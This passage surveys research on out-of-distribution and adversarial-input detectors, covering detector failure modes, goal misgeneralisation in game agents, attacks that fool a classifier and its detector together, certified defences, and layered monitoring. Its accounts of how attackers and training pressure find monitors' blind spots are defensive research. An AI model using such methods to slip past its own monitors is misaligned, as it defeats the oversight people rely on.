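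The last column of the table shows whether each detector scored photographs of new classes as more unfamiliar than sketches of familiar ones. All nine detectors did worse than chance, and most of the newer ones did worse than the baseline. A robot with such a detector would be more likely to stop for a drawing of a press than for a new machine.

A photograph of an ostrich shows the same sensitivity. ViM scored the original as more familiar than 99% of the images in ImageNet-OOD. After the researchers zoomed in on the bird, ViM scored the photograph as more familiar than only 62% of them, although the classifier still labelled it correctly with 98% confidence.

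Yang and colleagues also ran detectors on networks with random weights. An untrained network has no training distribution, so a sound detector should perform at chance. The detectors did on ImageNet-OOD, but they consistently scored blurred photographs as unfamiliar and noisy ones as familiar. Part of what they measure must therefore come from the network's design and the scoring rule rather than from training.

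### Why common scores answer a different question

Li and colleagues argue that these failures share a cause that better tuning cannot remove. A detector is supposed to determine whether an input comes from a different distribution than the training data. Softmax scores measure how uncertain a classifier is about which known label to give, and feature distances measure how unusual the network's representation of the input is. These measures often give the right answer, but they can also miss an input from a different distribution or flag one from the training distribution.

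Their main example is a classifier that distinguishes cats from dogs. An aeroplane looks like neither, but it may contain features that the classifier uses to tell the two apart. If pointed shapes usually indicate a cat, for instance, the aeroplane's nose and wings might lead to a confident "cat". The two probabilities must add up to one, so the classifier cannot indicate that neither label fits. Conversely, a photograph of a cat beside a dog may be ordinary but leave the classifier uncertain.

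Both errors occur in practice. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes, and networks are much less certain about them than about other ones. When Li and colleagues compared such photographs with ImageNet-OOD, the AUROC of the softmax-type scores was only about 0.6. They also tested 14 networks on three OOD collections, with thresholds set so that 5% of ordinary images caused false alarms. The maximum softmax detector missed 66.5% of the OOD images on average.

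Feature distances fail when the training task doesn't require the network to represent the relevant difference. Li and colleagues trained a network to classify aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy, and then showed it dogs. The features of dogs overlapped almost entirely with those of cats, and the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.537. The network could do the training task by classifying any four-legged animal as a cat, so it could discard whatever distinguishes dogs from cats.

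To test how much information the features retain for telling ordinary images from OOD ones, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of both. Unlike a real detector, this classifier saw OOD images in advance, but it still could not completely separate the difficult collections. They call the remaining error irreducible for any detector that uses those features. This is slightly too strong, since a non-linear classifier might separate more of the images.

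Another part of the error arose even though the features contained useful information. A network's features vary in many directions, and only a few of them distinguish a particular OOD collection from ordinary images. When the researchers used the OOD images to select the most useful directions, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the directions that worked best for one collection made detection worse on others, so someone with only ordinary images cannot tell which directions to use.

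The critique is right that these scores make errors that no choice of threshold can fix, but the scores are still useful. A detector that catches a third of foreign images at a false-alarm rate of 5% does much better than chance. Some misses are also harmless. Li and colleagues tested a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. At the same false-alarm rate, uncertainty scores missed about 95% of sentence pairs from a collection based on image captions. But the same three answers apply to captions, so the model may have judged many of those pairs correctly, as the film-review classifier did with reviews of businesses.

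### Outlier exposure, ensembles and scale

Outlier exposure tries to make uncertainty a better sign of unfamiliarity by training the classifier on examples of both. The training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{in}}}\,\ell(f(x),y) + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{\text{aux}}}\,\ell(f(x'),u),$$

where $\ell$ is the usual classification loss, $D_{\text{aux}}$ is a collection of outliers and $u$ gives every class the same probability. With presses, lathes and belts, the classifier learns to give each label a probability of one third when it sees an outlier. The weight $\alpha$ determines how much this matters compared with classifying ordinary images correctly.

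In Li and colleagues' experiment, outlier exposure improved the detection of most collections of new classes. It did not help with handwritten digits, probably because they looked so unlike the photographs used as outliers. It also lowered the classifier's accuracy on ordinary images and reduced its accuracy under covariate shift by more than 10%. The earlier argument that a detector can only remove wrong answers assumed that the model stays the same, but outlier exposure retrains the model and can therefore introduce new errors.

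Another approach is to add a class for "anything else". The researchers trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. It correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class, since they resemble cups, but it did badly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. The extra class works when its examples represent what will arrive later, but the factory doesn't know what will arrive.

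Ensembles use disagreement between several networks as a sign of unfamiliarity. We can divide the uncertainty of their average prediction into two parts:

$$\underbrace{H\big(\mathbb{E}_\theta[p_\theta]\big)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(p_\theta)\big]}_{\text{within networks}} + \underbrace{I(Y;\theta)}_{\text{disagreement}}$$

Here $p_\theta$ is the prediction of the network with weights $\theta$, $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and $I(Y;\theta)$ measures how much the label depends on which network makes the prediction. Suppose one network gives "press" a probability of 0.9 and "lathe" 0.1, and another gives the reverse. Their average gives each label 0.5, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each network's own prediction has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so disagreement accounts for the other 0.53. If both networks had given each label 0.5, the total would still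 be 1 bit, but none of it would come from disagreement.

Measuring disagreement between networks separates ambiguous images from those on which the networks learned different rules, which removes one of the confusions in softmax scores. Li and colleagues object that this disagreement shrinks as the networks train on more ordinary data, even though foreign inputs remain just as foreign. When they tested a method that represents uncertainty only about a network's last layer, detection worsened as the training set grew and approached that of a single network.

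The objection is less convincing for ensembles of whole networks. Different networks can give the same outputs on every ordinary input and still differ on other inputs, however much ordinary data they are trained on, but nothing ensures that they will differ. In Shafaei and colleagues' tests, an ensemble of five networks was less accurate on average than measuring an image's distance to the nearest training image.

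Scale helps more consistently. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the maximum softmax detector missed 83% of the images in ImageNet-OOD with a small network and 56% with the largest one, which was trained on images from across the internet. Larger networks trained on more varied data represent more differences, including some that the classification task doesn't require. But even with the largest network's features, the linear classifier trained on the OOD images had an error of more than 5%, and practical detectors did considerably worse.

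Some of the gains from scale may also come from training on the outliers. Li and colleagues found that detection improved abruptly, with little change in classification accuracy, for networks whose earlier training included the larger collection from which ImageNet-OOD comes. This improvement is useful in practice, because the detector works better on those classes, but it is much weaker as evidence about unanticipated shifts. It is also hard to know what a collection of internet images left out.

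Better generative models do not reliably help either. Li and colleagues gradually replaced the fitted covariance in the Mahalanobis score's Gaussian model with one that treats all directions alike. This made the model fit ordinary images less well but detect ImageNet-OOD better. They also tested a modern diffusion model, which learns to produce images by removing noise. It often accurately restored noisy pictures of textures absent from its training data, and its loss could not identify them as OOD. The sceptic in the factory-robot discussion feared that the autoencoder might likewise rebuild unfamiliar images well.

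### Judging detectors by the errors they catch

Guérin and colleagues propose judging monitors by the errors they catch. By that standard, a classifier's uncertainty may be useful even if it is a poor sign that an input is out-of-distribution (OOD). For example, an ambiguous photograph of a cat beside a dog is in-distribution, so an OOD detector should accept it. But the classifier may well label it wrongly, so a monitor for errors may be right to flag it.

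Yang and colleagues scored the same detectors on finding new classes and on finding the classifier's errors. In the test with sketches, the maximum softmax score had an AUROC of only 0.464 for finding new classes, but 0.768 for separating wrong predictions from right ones on the same images. The classifier had presumably mislabelled many of the sketches that the score wrongly flagged as new. The simple softmax baseline also beat every newer detector at finding errors in all five comparisons.

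One of the newer detectors uses the largest logit instead of the largest probability. On ImageNet-OOD it was slightly better than the softmax baseline at finding new classes, with an AUROC of 0.805 against 0.798, but worse at finding errors, with 0.841 against 0.869. Every image from a new class also counts as an error, but the two detectors ranked these images almost identically. The newer one gained its advantage by scoring misclassified images from known classes as more familiar, which is correct for detecting new classes but harmful when the aim is to prevent mistakes.

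Changing the detection target therefore means that some apparent failures of softmax scores no longer count as failures, but the most dangerous ones still do. When a classifier confidently labels an aeroplane "cat", the image is out of distribution and the label is wrong, so the detector fails whether its target is unfamiliar inputs or misclassified ones.

### A change of goal

Image benchmarks mostly test whether a detector flags inputs that a classifier cannot label, not whether it warns of goal misgeneralisation. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested detectors on goal misgeneralisation in CoinRun, a video game in which an agent runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. The coin was always at the far right during training but could be anywhere in the test levels, where the agent ran past it towards the right-hand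 wall.

The researchers let the agent ask for help at any step, and a second agent, trained on the test levels, then chose the action for it. They ran 1,000 levels for each method and compared methods that asked equally often. Five of the detectors used the agent's uncertainty about its next action, measured for example by the highest action probability. All five did better than never asking. But the agent rarely asked when it reached the coin. It mostly asked after reaching the wall where the coin used to be, when it had already made the mistake.

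Trinh and colleagues then applied Deep-SVDD, a method that trains a network to recognise unusual inputs, to both the raw images and the agent's internal features. It did better than the action scores, but no better overall than asking for help at random moments. Random requests significantly outperformed the action scores, probably because they often came early enough for the helper to guide the agent to the coin.

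The researchers next trained two policies on the test levels to decide when to ask for help. This would be impossible in a real deployment, but it shows what information was available. Both did far better than all the other methods. The policy that saw raw images asked for help on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The policy that saw only the agent's features asked on 6.1% of steps with the coin and 13.4% without it. It had learned to ask near ledges, where many of the coins were.

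This suggests that the agent's features did not represent the coin at all. The agent did not need to represent it, because it could earn its reward in training by running to the right. The evidence is indirect, since a policy might ignore information that its features do contain, and it comes from one game and one training method. Still, this is probably the clearest experimental example of the worry behind the regress, because the same gap in what the agent learned explains both why it pursued the wrong goal and why the detector failed to flag the shift.

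*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a similar change of goal in a maze game. An agent trained with the reward always in the upper right corner learned to go to that corner, and it ignored the reward when the researchers moved it. In follow-up experiments on both CoinRun and the maze, members of Trinh's group reported that elaborate detectors again did poorly, and that a simple rule of asking for help after spending a while on a level without solving it did better. They had not published the details when they announced this result.

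The rule works because an agent with the wrong goal usually fails to finish the level, so the rule needs no representation of the coin or the maze's reward. However, it can react only after time has passed without success. The delay does little harm in a game where the agent can turn back, but a factory robot might already have knocked over something beside the parts tray. The robot might also finish its task on time but cause damage along the way, which the rule would miss.

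Robot detectors can do much better on other shifts. *Generative Control as Optimization* (2026) describes a robot controller that computes its actions by optimisation and uses the course of that optimisation to detect unfamiliar tasks. The test used two sets of tasks from LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated robot manipulation, and treated one as ordinary and the other as OOD. The detector had an AUROC of 0.93, compared with 0.53 for a baseline. At its chosen threshold it flagged 84% of the OOD cases and 10% of the ordinary ones, and its warnings came early enough to save, on average, 44% of the time the robot would have spent on an unfamiliar task. However, these results come from a single pair of task sets, and rankings on one pair have often failed to hold on others.

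### Failures shared with the model and failures of the detector alone

When a detector misses an image from a new class, the model also misclassifies it, because none of its labels is correct. In Li and colleagues' tests, the maximum softmax detector missed about two-thirds of the new images, so they received wrong labels with no warning.

A detector and the model it monitors can fail together for different reasons. To test whether they share a cause, we can train a classifier on examples of the shift, using only the information that the detector had. Li and colleagues' linear classifiers and Trinh and colleagues' help policies are tests of this kind. If even this classifier cannot identify the shift, the information is probably missing, and any other detector that relies on the same features will have the same difficulty. In the cases of the dogs that looked like cats and the coin absent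 from the agent's features, the detector seems to have inherited this problem from the model.

Other failures come from the detector alone. The coin was visible in the raw images, and a policy trained on the test levels used it, but Deep-SVDD gave it too little weight, perhaps because it covers only a few pixels. The Mahalanobis score missed images that its features could have distinguished, because it also counted irrelevant directions. High densities for foreign images and overfitting to known outliers are faults in the detector's model or training, and they can occur even when the guarded model works well. The zoomed ostrich shows the opposite error, because its familiarity score fell although the classifier still labelled it correctly.

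A detector's own failures are easier to repair because the necessary information is already available. But the classifiers and policies that revealed this information had all been trained on examples of the shift in question. The engineers could likewise train on examples of any machine they can photograph in advance. For an unforeseen machine, they would have to guess which differences matter.

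## Experiments with inputs that fool a classifier and its detector together

Benchmark designers collect unfamiliar images without any particular detector in mind, but an attacker can study the detector and choose an input that it will miss. Attack experiments on image classifiers have mostly found that adding a detector makes the attacker's task only a little harder.

### One function with an extra output

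A classifier and its detector form one function with "flagged" as an extra output, so an attacker can target them together by finding an input that the classifier mislabels and the detector lets pass. If both are neural networks, so is the combination, and methods for fooling one network usually work on the pair.

Suppose a photograph of a press has a million slightly altered versions and the classifier mislabels 100,000 of them. A detector that flags 99.9% of the mislabelled versions misses 100. If the alterations arose by chance, the detector would reduce the share of harmful inputs from 10% to 0.01%, which is an excellent result. But an attacker needs only one of the remaining 100, so the protection against an attacker depends on how hard it is to find one.

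A detector makes it harder to find inputs that fool both it and the classifier when the changes that produce a wrong label also tend to raise the detector's score. Tramèr's theorem allows for some added difficulty, but only experiments can show how large it is for a given detector.

### Ten detectors re-tested

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, re-tested ten detectors of adversarial inputs from seven recent papers. They used handwritten digits from MNIST and small photographs from CIFAR-10, and considered attackers with three levels of knowledge about the detector. An attacker with no knowledge targets the classifier and is unaware of the detector. One with limited knowledge knows the detector's design and training method but not its parameters or exact training data. One with full knowledge also knows the parameters.

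Six of the ten detectors were much less effective than their designers had reported, even when the attacker didn't know about them. For example, a network that read the classifier's inner layers caught 99% of the inputs from simple attacks. Against a stronger attack, the best version Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81%, with a false-alarm rate of 28%.

None of the ten withstood an attacker with full knowledge. The table shows results for four of them, with the average size of the change that the attacker needed, measured as a Euclidean distance:

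| Detector and images | Caught when the attacker ignored it | Change needed without the detector | Change needed with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class for adversarial inputs, digits | 98.5% | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Separate detection network, digits | 98% | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| Network reading inner layers, photographs | 81% | 0.169 | 0.227 |
| Disagreement under random dropout, digits | 75% | 2.05 | 3.68 |

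The detectors in the top two rows caught about 98% of adversarial digits, yet the attacker could evade them every time with changes only slightly larger than before. The high catch rates therefore applied only to attackers who were not trying to avoid detection. Keeping the parameters secret did not help much. Against the network with the extra class, an attacker who had only a similar network trained on different data still succeeded 98% of the time.

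The dropout detector switches off random parts of the classifier and checks whether its predictions change. It caught 60% of the inputs from Carlini and Wagner's first full-knowledge attack, but their second attack succeeded 98% of the time. One failed attack is therefore weak evidence that a detector is robust. The dropout detector was still the most effective of the ten detectors. On photographs, it forced the attacker to make changes about five times as large, although people still could not see them.

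Some supposed signs of an attack were artifacts of the dataset. Hendrycks and Gimpel had noticed that adversarial digits differ from natural ones in directions along which natural digits hardly vary. Carlini and Wagner traced this to the border pixels, which are almost always black in MNIST but which typical attacks alter slightly. The difference was absent from the photographs, and an attacker who knew of it could avoid it on digits too.

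One of the ten detectors was itself a stack of simple classifiers, applied in series to different layers of the network, and it accepted an image only if all of them did. Its designers had reported that the first stage caught 80% of adversarial inputs without any false alarms. Against the stronger attack, the first stage caught 62% of adversarial digits and flagged 37% of ordinary ones. False alarms accumulated from stage to stage, and the whole stack flagged 92% of ordinary digits and 98% of ordinary photographs.

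Carlini and Wagner recommend testing detectors against strong attacks designed with knowledge of how the detector works, a practice now called adaptive evaluation. They also recommend that researchers test on more than handwritten digits and report recall at a 1% false-alarm rate rather than a single accuracy figure. This advice is sound, but an adaptive evaluation is less informative when the attack is weak, as the dropout detector showed.

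### Attacks aimed only at the classifier

A detector can fail even when the attacker ignores it. Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors*, tested 16 post-hoc detectors, which developers can add to a finished classifier without retraining it. The attacks targeted the classifier alone, so this was the easiest of Carlini and Wagner's three tests. The table gives the AUROC of five detectors for separating altered ImageNet photographs from ordinary ones. One attack could change each colour value by up to 4/255, and the other looked for the smallest change that would alter the label:

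| Detector | Attack with changes up to 4/255 | Attack with the smallest change |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 0.041 | 0.608 |
| ODIN | 0.009 | 0.655 |
| Distance to nearest training images | 0.557 | 0.581 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.9995 | 0.492 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.952 | 0.651 |

The maximum softmax detector nearly always scored the altered photographs as more familiar than ordinary ones, even though the attack was not designed to fool it. This probably happened because the attack made the classifier very confident of a wrong label. Twelve of the 16 detectors had an AUROC below 0.06 against this attack.

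The other attack stops as soon as the label changes, which leaves the classifier with low confidence in the new label. None of the 16 detectors scored above 0.66 against it. The Mahalanobis detector was nearly perfect against the first attack but no better than chance against this one, although both attacks fooled the classifier almost every time.

Flagging suspiciously confident classifications as well as hesitant ones would catch the attack in the middle column, but an attacker who knew about this rule could aim for an ordinary level of confidence.

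Lorenz and colleagues propose a series of increasingly demanding tests that ends with adaptive attacks. They want every designer of an OOD detector to run at least the easiest test, but they do not think resistance to adaptive attacks should be the ultimate goal. This seems reasonable for a detector meant only for natural shifts, as long as nobody relies on it for security.

### Altered images of unfamiliar things

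An attacker who starts from a photograph of a press has to change the classifier's label and evade the detector. If the photograph shows a new kind of machine, every label the classifier can give is already wrong, so the attacker only has to evade the detector.

In *Better the Devil you Know*, Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019) tested such attacks on classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. An attacker with full knowledge altered images of other things, drawn from five collections, to make the classifier give them a particular label with high confidence. With its threshold set for a false-alarm rate of 5%, the detector ODIN caught more than 78% of the unaltered images from each collection. When the attacker could change each colour value by up to 8/255, ODIN missed between 69% and 82% of the altered images from four of the collections. At 16/255 it missed at least 97%. On the fifth collection,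 random noise, ODIN missed almost none of the altered images with one network but nearly all with another.

ODIN uses low confidence as a sign that an image is unfamiliar, so the changes that made the classifier confident in the attacker's chosen wrong label also hid the image from the detector. In one set of examples, these changes raised the classifier's average confidence on unfamiliar images from 0.53 to 1.00.

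Another detector in the experiment used a method like outlier exposure, but with synthetic outliers. It missed about 17% of unaltered ImageNet images and 46% of those altered by up to 8/255. The miss rate barely rose at 16/255, and it did not approach 100% even when the attacker could change the images without limit. The attack must have failed to find inputs that the detector would accept, because an attacker with no limit could turn any image into a real CIFAR-10 photograph, and the detector accepts 95% of those. The plateau is therefore not evidence of robustness. Sehwag and colleagues suspect that the attack got too little information from the network to guide its search.

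Sehwag and colleagues tested two detectors of adversarial inputs, which might catch what an OOD detector misses, on altered unfamiliar images. Feature squeezing compares the classifier's outputs before and after simplifying the image, for instance by smoothing it. The attacker evaded feature squeezing and obtained the chosen label for all the images tested on the CIFAR-10 classifier. Against MagNet, which uses autoencoders, the attacker succeeded on the same task with between 92% and 97% of the altered images from every collection except handwritten digits, where the success rate was 18%.

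MagNet did much better when the ordinary images were handwritten digits. The attacker then succeeded with about 1% of unfamiliar images or fewer, compared with 32% of ordinary digits. Photographs differ so much from digits that the autoencoder's rebuilding error was about ten times the threshold, too high for small changes to bring it under. The attacker's two conditions do conflict here, but the conflict depends on the unfamiliar images being very unlike the ordinary ones.

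Sehwag and colleagues tested these detectors on their own, not behind an OOD detector, so the experiment does not measure how often the combination fails. An attacker facing both would have to meet a further condition. The results suggest that the attacker could often meet each condition separately, but they do not show how often the attacker could meet all of them at once.

### Stronger detectors and ensembles

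Networks trained on very large image collections are much better at recognising new classes, and one might expect their detectors to be harder to fool. Fort (2022), in *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, examined a large network fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. The images from new classes came from CIFAR-10, which looks similar but shows different things. The best detectors slightly exceeded the human benchmark of about 0.96 on this task. Fort then altered 128 of the new images by up to 1/255 per colour value, using full knowledge of the detector:

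| Detector | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 0.943 | 0.275 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.980 | 0.413 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.971 | 0.718 |
| CLIP | 0.947 | below 0.10 |

The detector based on CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, compares each image with the names of the familiar and unfamiliar classes. It was the easiest detector to fool, even though it was given the unfamiliar class names in advance.

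The relative Mahalanobis score subtracts a background distance from the usual one. If $d_c(x)$ is the Mahalanobis distance to class $c$ and $d_0(x)$ is the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training images together, the score is

$$S(x) = \min_c d_c(x) - d_0(x).$$

A change that moves an image away from every class and from the training images as a whole affects both terms, so its effects partly cancel out. This may explain why the score was harder to manipulate. Its advantage was much smaller when the unfamiliar images were house numbers, where its AUROC fell to 0.432 and the ordinary Mahalanobis score's AUROC fell to 0.345.

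Fort also averaged the scores of two different networks and attacked the average. With the Mahalanobis score, the ensemble had an AUROC of 0.687 under attack, compared with 0.561 and 0.549 for the two networks attacked separately. With the relative score, the ensemble had 0.786, compared with 0.698 and 0.685. Adding a second network helped even when the attacker knew about it, but the ensemble's AUROC was still far below the 0.977 it had on unaltered images.

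The size of the image the attacker could alter mattered even more. The network enlarges each photograph from 32 by 32 pixels to 384 by 384, which gives the attacker 144 times as many pixels to alter. When Fort restricted the changes to the small original, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis detector fell only from 0.980 to 0.931. Fort used a standard attack and describes its settings as arbitrary, so a more careful attacker might do better in all these comparisons.

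### Searching for blind spots

Tiny, precisely chosen changes to pixels are unlikely to occur by accident. Yoon, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers*, therefore searched among more natural variations. They rotated, moved, rescaled and sheared outlier images, changed their colours, or used an image generator to create new outliers of the same kind. The search used only the detector's scores. The ordinary images came from CIFAR-10, and the outliers were house numbers and celebrities' faces.

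Eleven of the detectors had AUROCs of at least 0.93 on unaltered house numbers, and several scored too close to perfect for the benchmark to distinguish them. The search revealed larger differences. The Mahalanobis detector fell from 0.993 to 0.484 when the researchers could choose the colours, because it confidently accepted pink and cyan images. CSI, which compares images in features learned without labels, fell only from 0.998 to 0.992, probably because its training had used similar changes of colour and position.

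CSI again did best on generated house numbers, with an AUROC of 0.893. But the most familiar-looking house number that the search found scored as more familiar than about 3,100 of 10,000 ordinary test images, so a threshold that flags 5% of ordinary images would miss it.

Yoon and colleagues also checked whether the outliers that fooled one detector fooled the others. This happened more often between detectors of similar design, such as those that used a classifier's confidence. The Mahalanobis detector was also vulnerable to outliers that fooled other detectors. But outlier exposure and CSI, which work differently, each detected the outliers that fooled the other.

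This is some of the best evidence that detectors of different designs do not have to fail together. However, the search targeted one detector at a time. An attacker facing both would look for an input that both accept, and such an input could exist even though their individual worst cases differ.

### Training detectors to resist attack

The main defence is adversarial training, in which developers attack the network during training and teach it to give the right output anyway. On a CIFAR-10 classifier, it reduced the success rate of Sehwag and colleagues' attack, with a perturbation limit of 8/255, from 100% to 22.9% when the attacker started from photographs like those in the training data. But the attack still succeeded with 44.9% of ImageNet images and 87.9% of random noise images. Robustness learned on familiar images carried over only partly to unfamiliar ones, so the defence is itself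 vulnerable to distributional shift.

Sehwag and colleagues then added a "background" class for everything unfamiliar and extended adversarial training to it, with 5,000 images from a collection of outliers. The table shows how often an attacker who could change colour values by up to 8/255 evaded the background class and also obtained the chosen label. VOC12 is another standard collection of photographs:

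| Outliers used in training | Attacks from ImageNet | Attacks from VOC12 | Attacks from internet photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.9% | 54.9% | 46.3% |
| ImageNet | 7.4% | 36.3% | 34.7% |
| VOC12 | 15.8% | 32.2% | 33.1% |
| Internet photographs | 39.1% | 54.5% | 0.9% |
| All three, plus handwritten digits | 8.6% | 31.6% | 1.3% |

Training on ImageNet or VOC12 also helped against the other collections. Training on internet photographs almost eliminated successful attacks from that collection but made hardly any difference to attacks from VOC12. The benefit also depended on the size of the changes. After training on all four collections, an attacker allowed changes of up to 16/255 still succeeded with 49% of ImageNet images and 80% of VOC12 images.

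The background class lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by at most 1% with one collection and 3.1% with all four. Adversarial training itself caused a larger drop, from 95.1% for the undefended network to 87.2%.

Developers can also train a detector to be certifiably robust. One method, interval bound propagation, calculates the range of values that each part of the network can take. Suppose that part of a network computes $2a - b$ from two pixels with values 0.50 and 0.30, and that an attacker can change each by 0.01. Then $a$ lies between 0.49 and 0.51 and $b$ between 0.29 and 0.31, so the result lies between 0.67 and 0.73. Repeating this through every layer gives an upper limit on the network's confidence. If the limit is low enough for the detector to flag the image, no change of the permitted size can get it past the detector. The limit can be higher than any confidence the network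 could actually reach, because the calculation assumes that every part can take its worst value at once.

Yoon and colleagues included a detector certified in this way, called GOOD, in their search. They also tested three adversarially trained detectors, among them ROWL, which is Sehwag and colleagues' approach with background classes. The table gives AUROCs for house numbers, with outlier exposure as an example of a detector without such training:

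| Detector | Unaltered | Pixel changes up to 0.01 | Rotated, moved or rescaled | Generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 0.997 | 0.566 | 0.751 | 0.620 |
| ROWL | 0.997 | 0.875 | 0.675 | 0.659 |
| ACET | 0.966 | 0.905 | 0.753 | 0.425 |
| ATOM | 0.996 | 0.992 | 0.908 | 0.616 |
| GOOD | 0.943 | 0.714 | 0.565 | 0.515 |

All four robust detectors withstood small pixel changes better than outlier exposure did. ATOM, which trains on especially informative outliers, lost almost no detection performance. GOOD, the certified detector, did worse than the other three, but the comparison is slightly unfair to it. The attack used only the detectors' scores, and a stronger one might lower ATOM's result, whereas no attack of the permitted size can push GOOD below its certified level.

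The detectors mostly protected only against the kind of change their designers had in mind. Rotating an image changes many pixels by more than 0.01, so GOOD's certificate does not cover rotation, and GOOD's AUROC fell nearly to chance. Against such changes, ROWL and GOOD were worse than outlier exposure, and only ATOM was clearly better. On generated images, none of the four was much better than outlier exposure.

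Certification can also greatly reduce accuracy on ordinary photographs. Sehwag and colleagues used a CIFAR-10 classifier trained by another certification method for changes of up to 2/255. It classified 66.2% of ordinary photographs correctly, but the same network trained for changes of up to 8/255 classified only 27.1% correctly. These figures come from 2018 methods and a fairly small network.

A certificate also applies only around the inputs it was calculated for. On a certified classifier of handwritten digits, the attack succeeded on 0.6% of digits but on 72.1% of ImageNet images, with changes of the same size. Detectors such as GOOD address this by certifying around outliers, but their developers still have to choose which outliers to train on.

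### Chosen inputs and natural shifts

The appearance of the new machine in the factory depends on its purpose and manufacturer, not on the detector's weaknesses, so the failure rates in these experiments are weak evidence of how often the detector will miss it. ODIN missed nearly all of the altered photographs at 16/255 but caught most of the unaltered ones, and only the result for unaltered photographs resembles what happens when new machines arrive by chance.

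Attack experiments are more informative about what a detector responds to. The search found that the Mahalanobis detector more readily accepted pink and cyan images, a flaw that coloured lighting in the factory might also trigger. The detector that relied on black borders would have been useless for any images without them, even if nobody attacked it. Natural shifts can expose such flaws, though less often than a deliberate search does.

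Guarantees carry over more fully to changes that no attacker caused, because a certificate that covers every change of a given size also covers those made by a dirty lens or a worn sensor. But it will rarely cover a new kind of machine, which usually differs from the certified examples by more than a small change.

Some cases fall between the two. Suppose the engineers retrain the robot to finish more tasks and penalise it for each unnecessary stop. Training then favours any behaviour that does not trigger the detector, even if it is unsafe. Nobody intends an attack, but training searches for the detector's blind spots much as an attacker would, so the pessimistic results become relevant again.

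## Adding further detectors

If the factory's detector misses some dangerous inputs, the engineers can add a second or a third. Safety researchers call this defence in depth. Dung and Mai (2025) point out in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that extra layers add no protection if every layer has exactly the same failure modes. Most layers probably share some but not all of their failure modes, so the useful question is how much protection they provide together.

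### How misses combine

A stack in which any detector can trigger abstention lets a harmful input through only if they all miss it. If $M_i$ is the event that detector $i$ misses a randomly chosen harmful input, the probability of this is

$$P(M_1)\times P(M_2\mid M_1)\times\dots\times P(M_n\mid M_1,\dots,M_{n-1}).$$

The joint miss rate of several detectors is the first detector's miss rate multiplied by each later detector's miss rate on the inputs that all the earlier ones missed, rather than by its overall miss rate. Suppose two detectors each miss 10% of harmful inputs. If they err independently, they jointly miss 10% of 10%, or 1%. If the second misses 60% of what the first missed, they jointly miss 6%. We could not distinguish these cases by testing each detector separately, because each would miss 10% either way.

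Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, write the same quantity for two detectors with miss rates $m_1$ and $m_2$ as

$$m_1m_2+\rho\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses. In the example this is $1\%+9\%\times\rho$, so a joint miss rate of 6% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56. Even then the second detector prevents four-tenths of the remaining errors.

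Misses can be correlated even if the detectors have nothing in common, simply because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose one harmful input in ten is hard, and each detector misses hard inputs with probability 55% and the rest with probability 5%. Each detector then misses 10% overall. On any particular input their verdicts are independent, yet two detectors jointly miss 3.25% of harmful inputs, because an input that got past one detector is more likely to be a hard one. If $\theta(x)$ is the probability that a detector misses input $x$, the joint miss rate of two such detectors is

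$$\mathbb{E}[\theta^2]=\mathbb{E}[\theta]^2+\mathrm{Var}(\theta),$$

which exceeds the independent prediction whenever difficulty varies.

Even an endless chain of detectors may let some harmful inputs through. Suppose the first detector catches half of them, the second a quarter of what remains, the third an eighth of what then remains, and so on. The share that gets through is

$$\tfrac12\times\tfrac34\times\tfrac78\times\tfrac{15}{16}\times\cdots\approx 0.29.$$

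After five detectors the miss rate is down to 29.8%, and the infinitely many that follow reduce it by less than one percentage point. If every detector instead caught at least a tenth of what reached it, the miss rate would shrink towards zero, falling below 1% within 44 detectors. An endless chain therefore works only if later detectors keep catching enough of the inputs that all the earlier ones missed. If 5% of dangerous machines differ from ordinary ones only in ways that a camera cannot register, no number of camera-based detectors will reduce the miss rate below 5%.

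### How false alarms combine

Each new detector also brings its own false alarms. If ten independent detectors each flag 1% of ordinary inputs, together they flag $1-0.99^{10}$, or about 9.6%. The total would be 1% if they all flagged the same inputs and 10% if no two flagged the same input.

Positive correlation therefore reduces false alarms but makes both detectors more likely to miss the same input. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) illustrates this with two steps in an automated agent's work, each with a 5% error rate. If the errors were independent, at least one step would fail 9.75% of the time and both would fail 0.25% of the time. With the correlation measured in the agent, at least one fails 8.33% of the time and both fail 1.67% of the time. An ideal second detector would agree with the first on ordinary inputs and catch the harmful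 inputs that the first misses.

How much these false alarms matter depends on how many errors the second detector prevents. Suppose 100 of 10,000 inputs are harmful, and the first detector misses 10 of them. An independent second detector with a 1% false-alarm rate causes about 98 more unnecessary stops. That is about 11 unnecessary stops for each error prevented if it catches 9 of the 10 missed inputs, and about 25 if it catches only 4.

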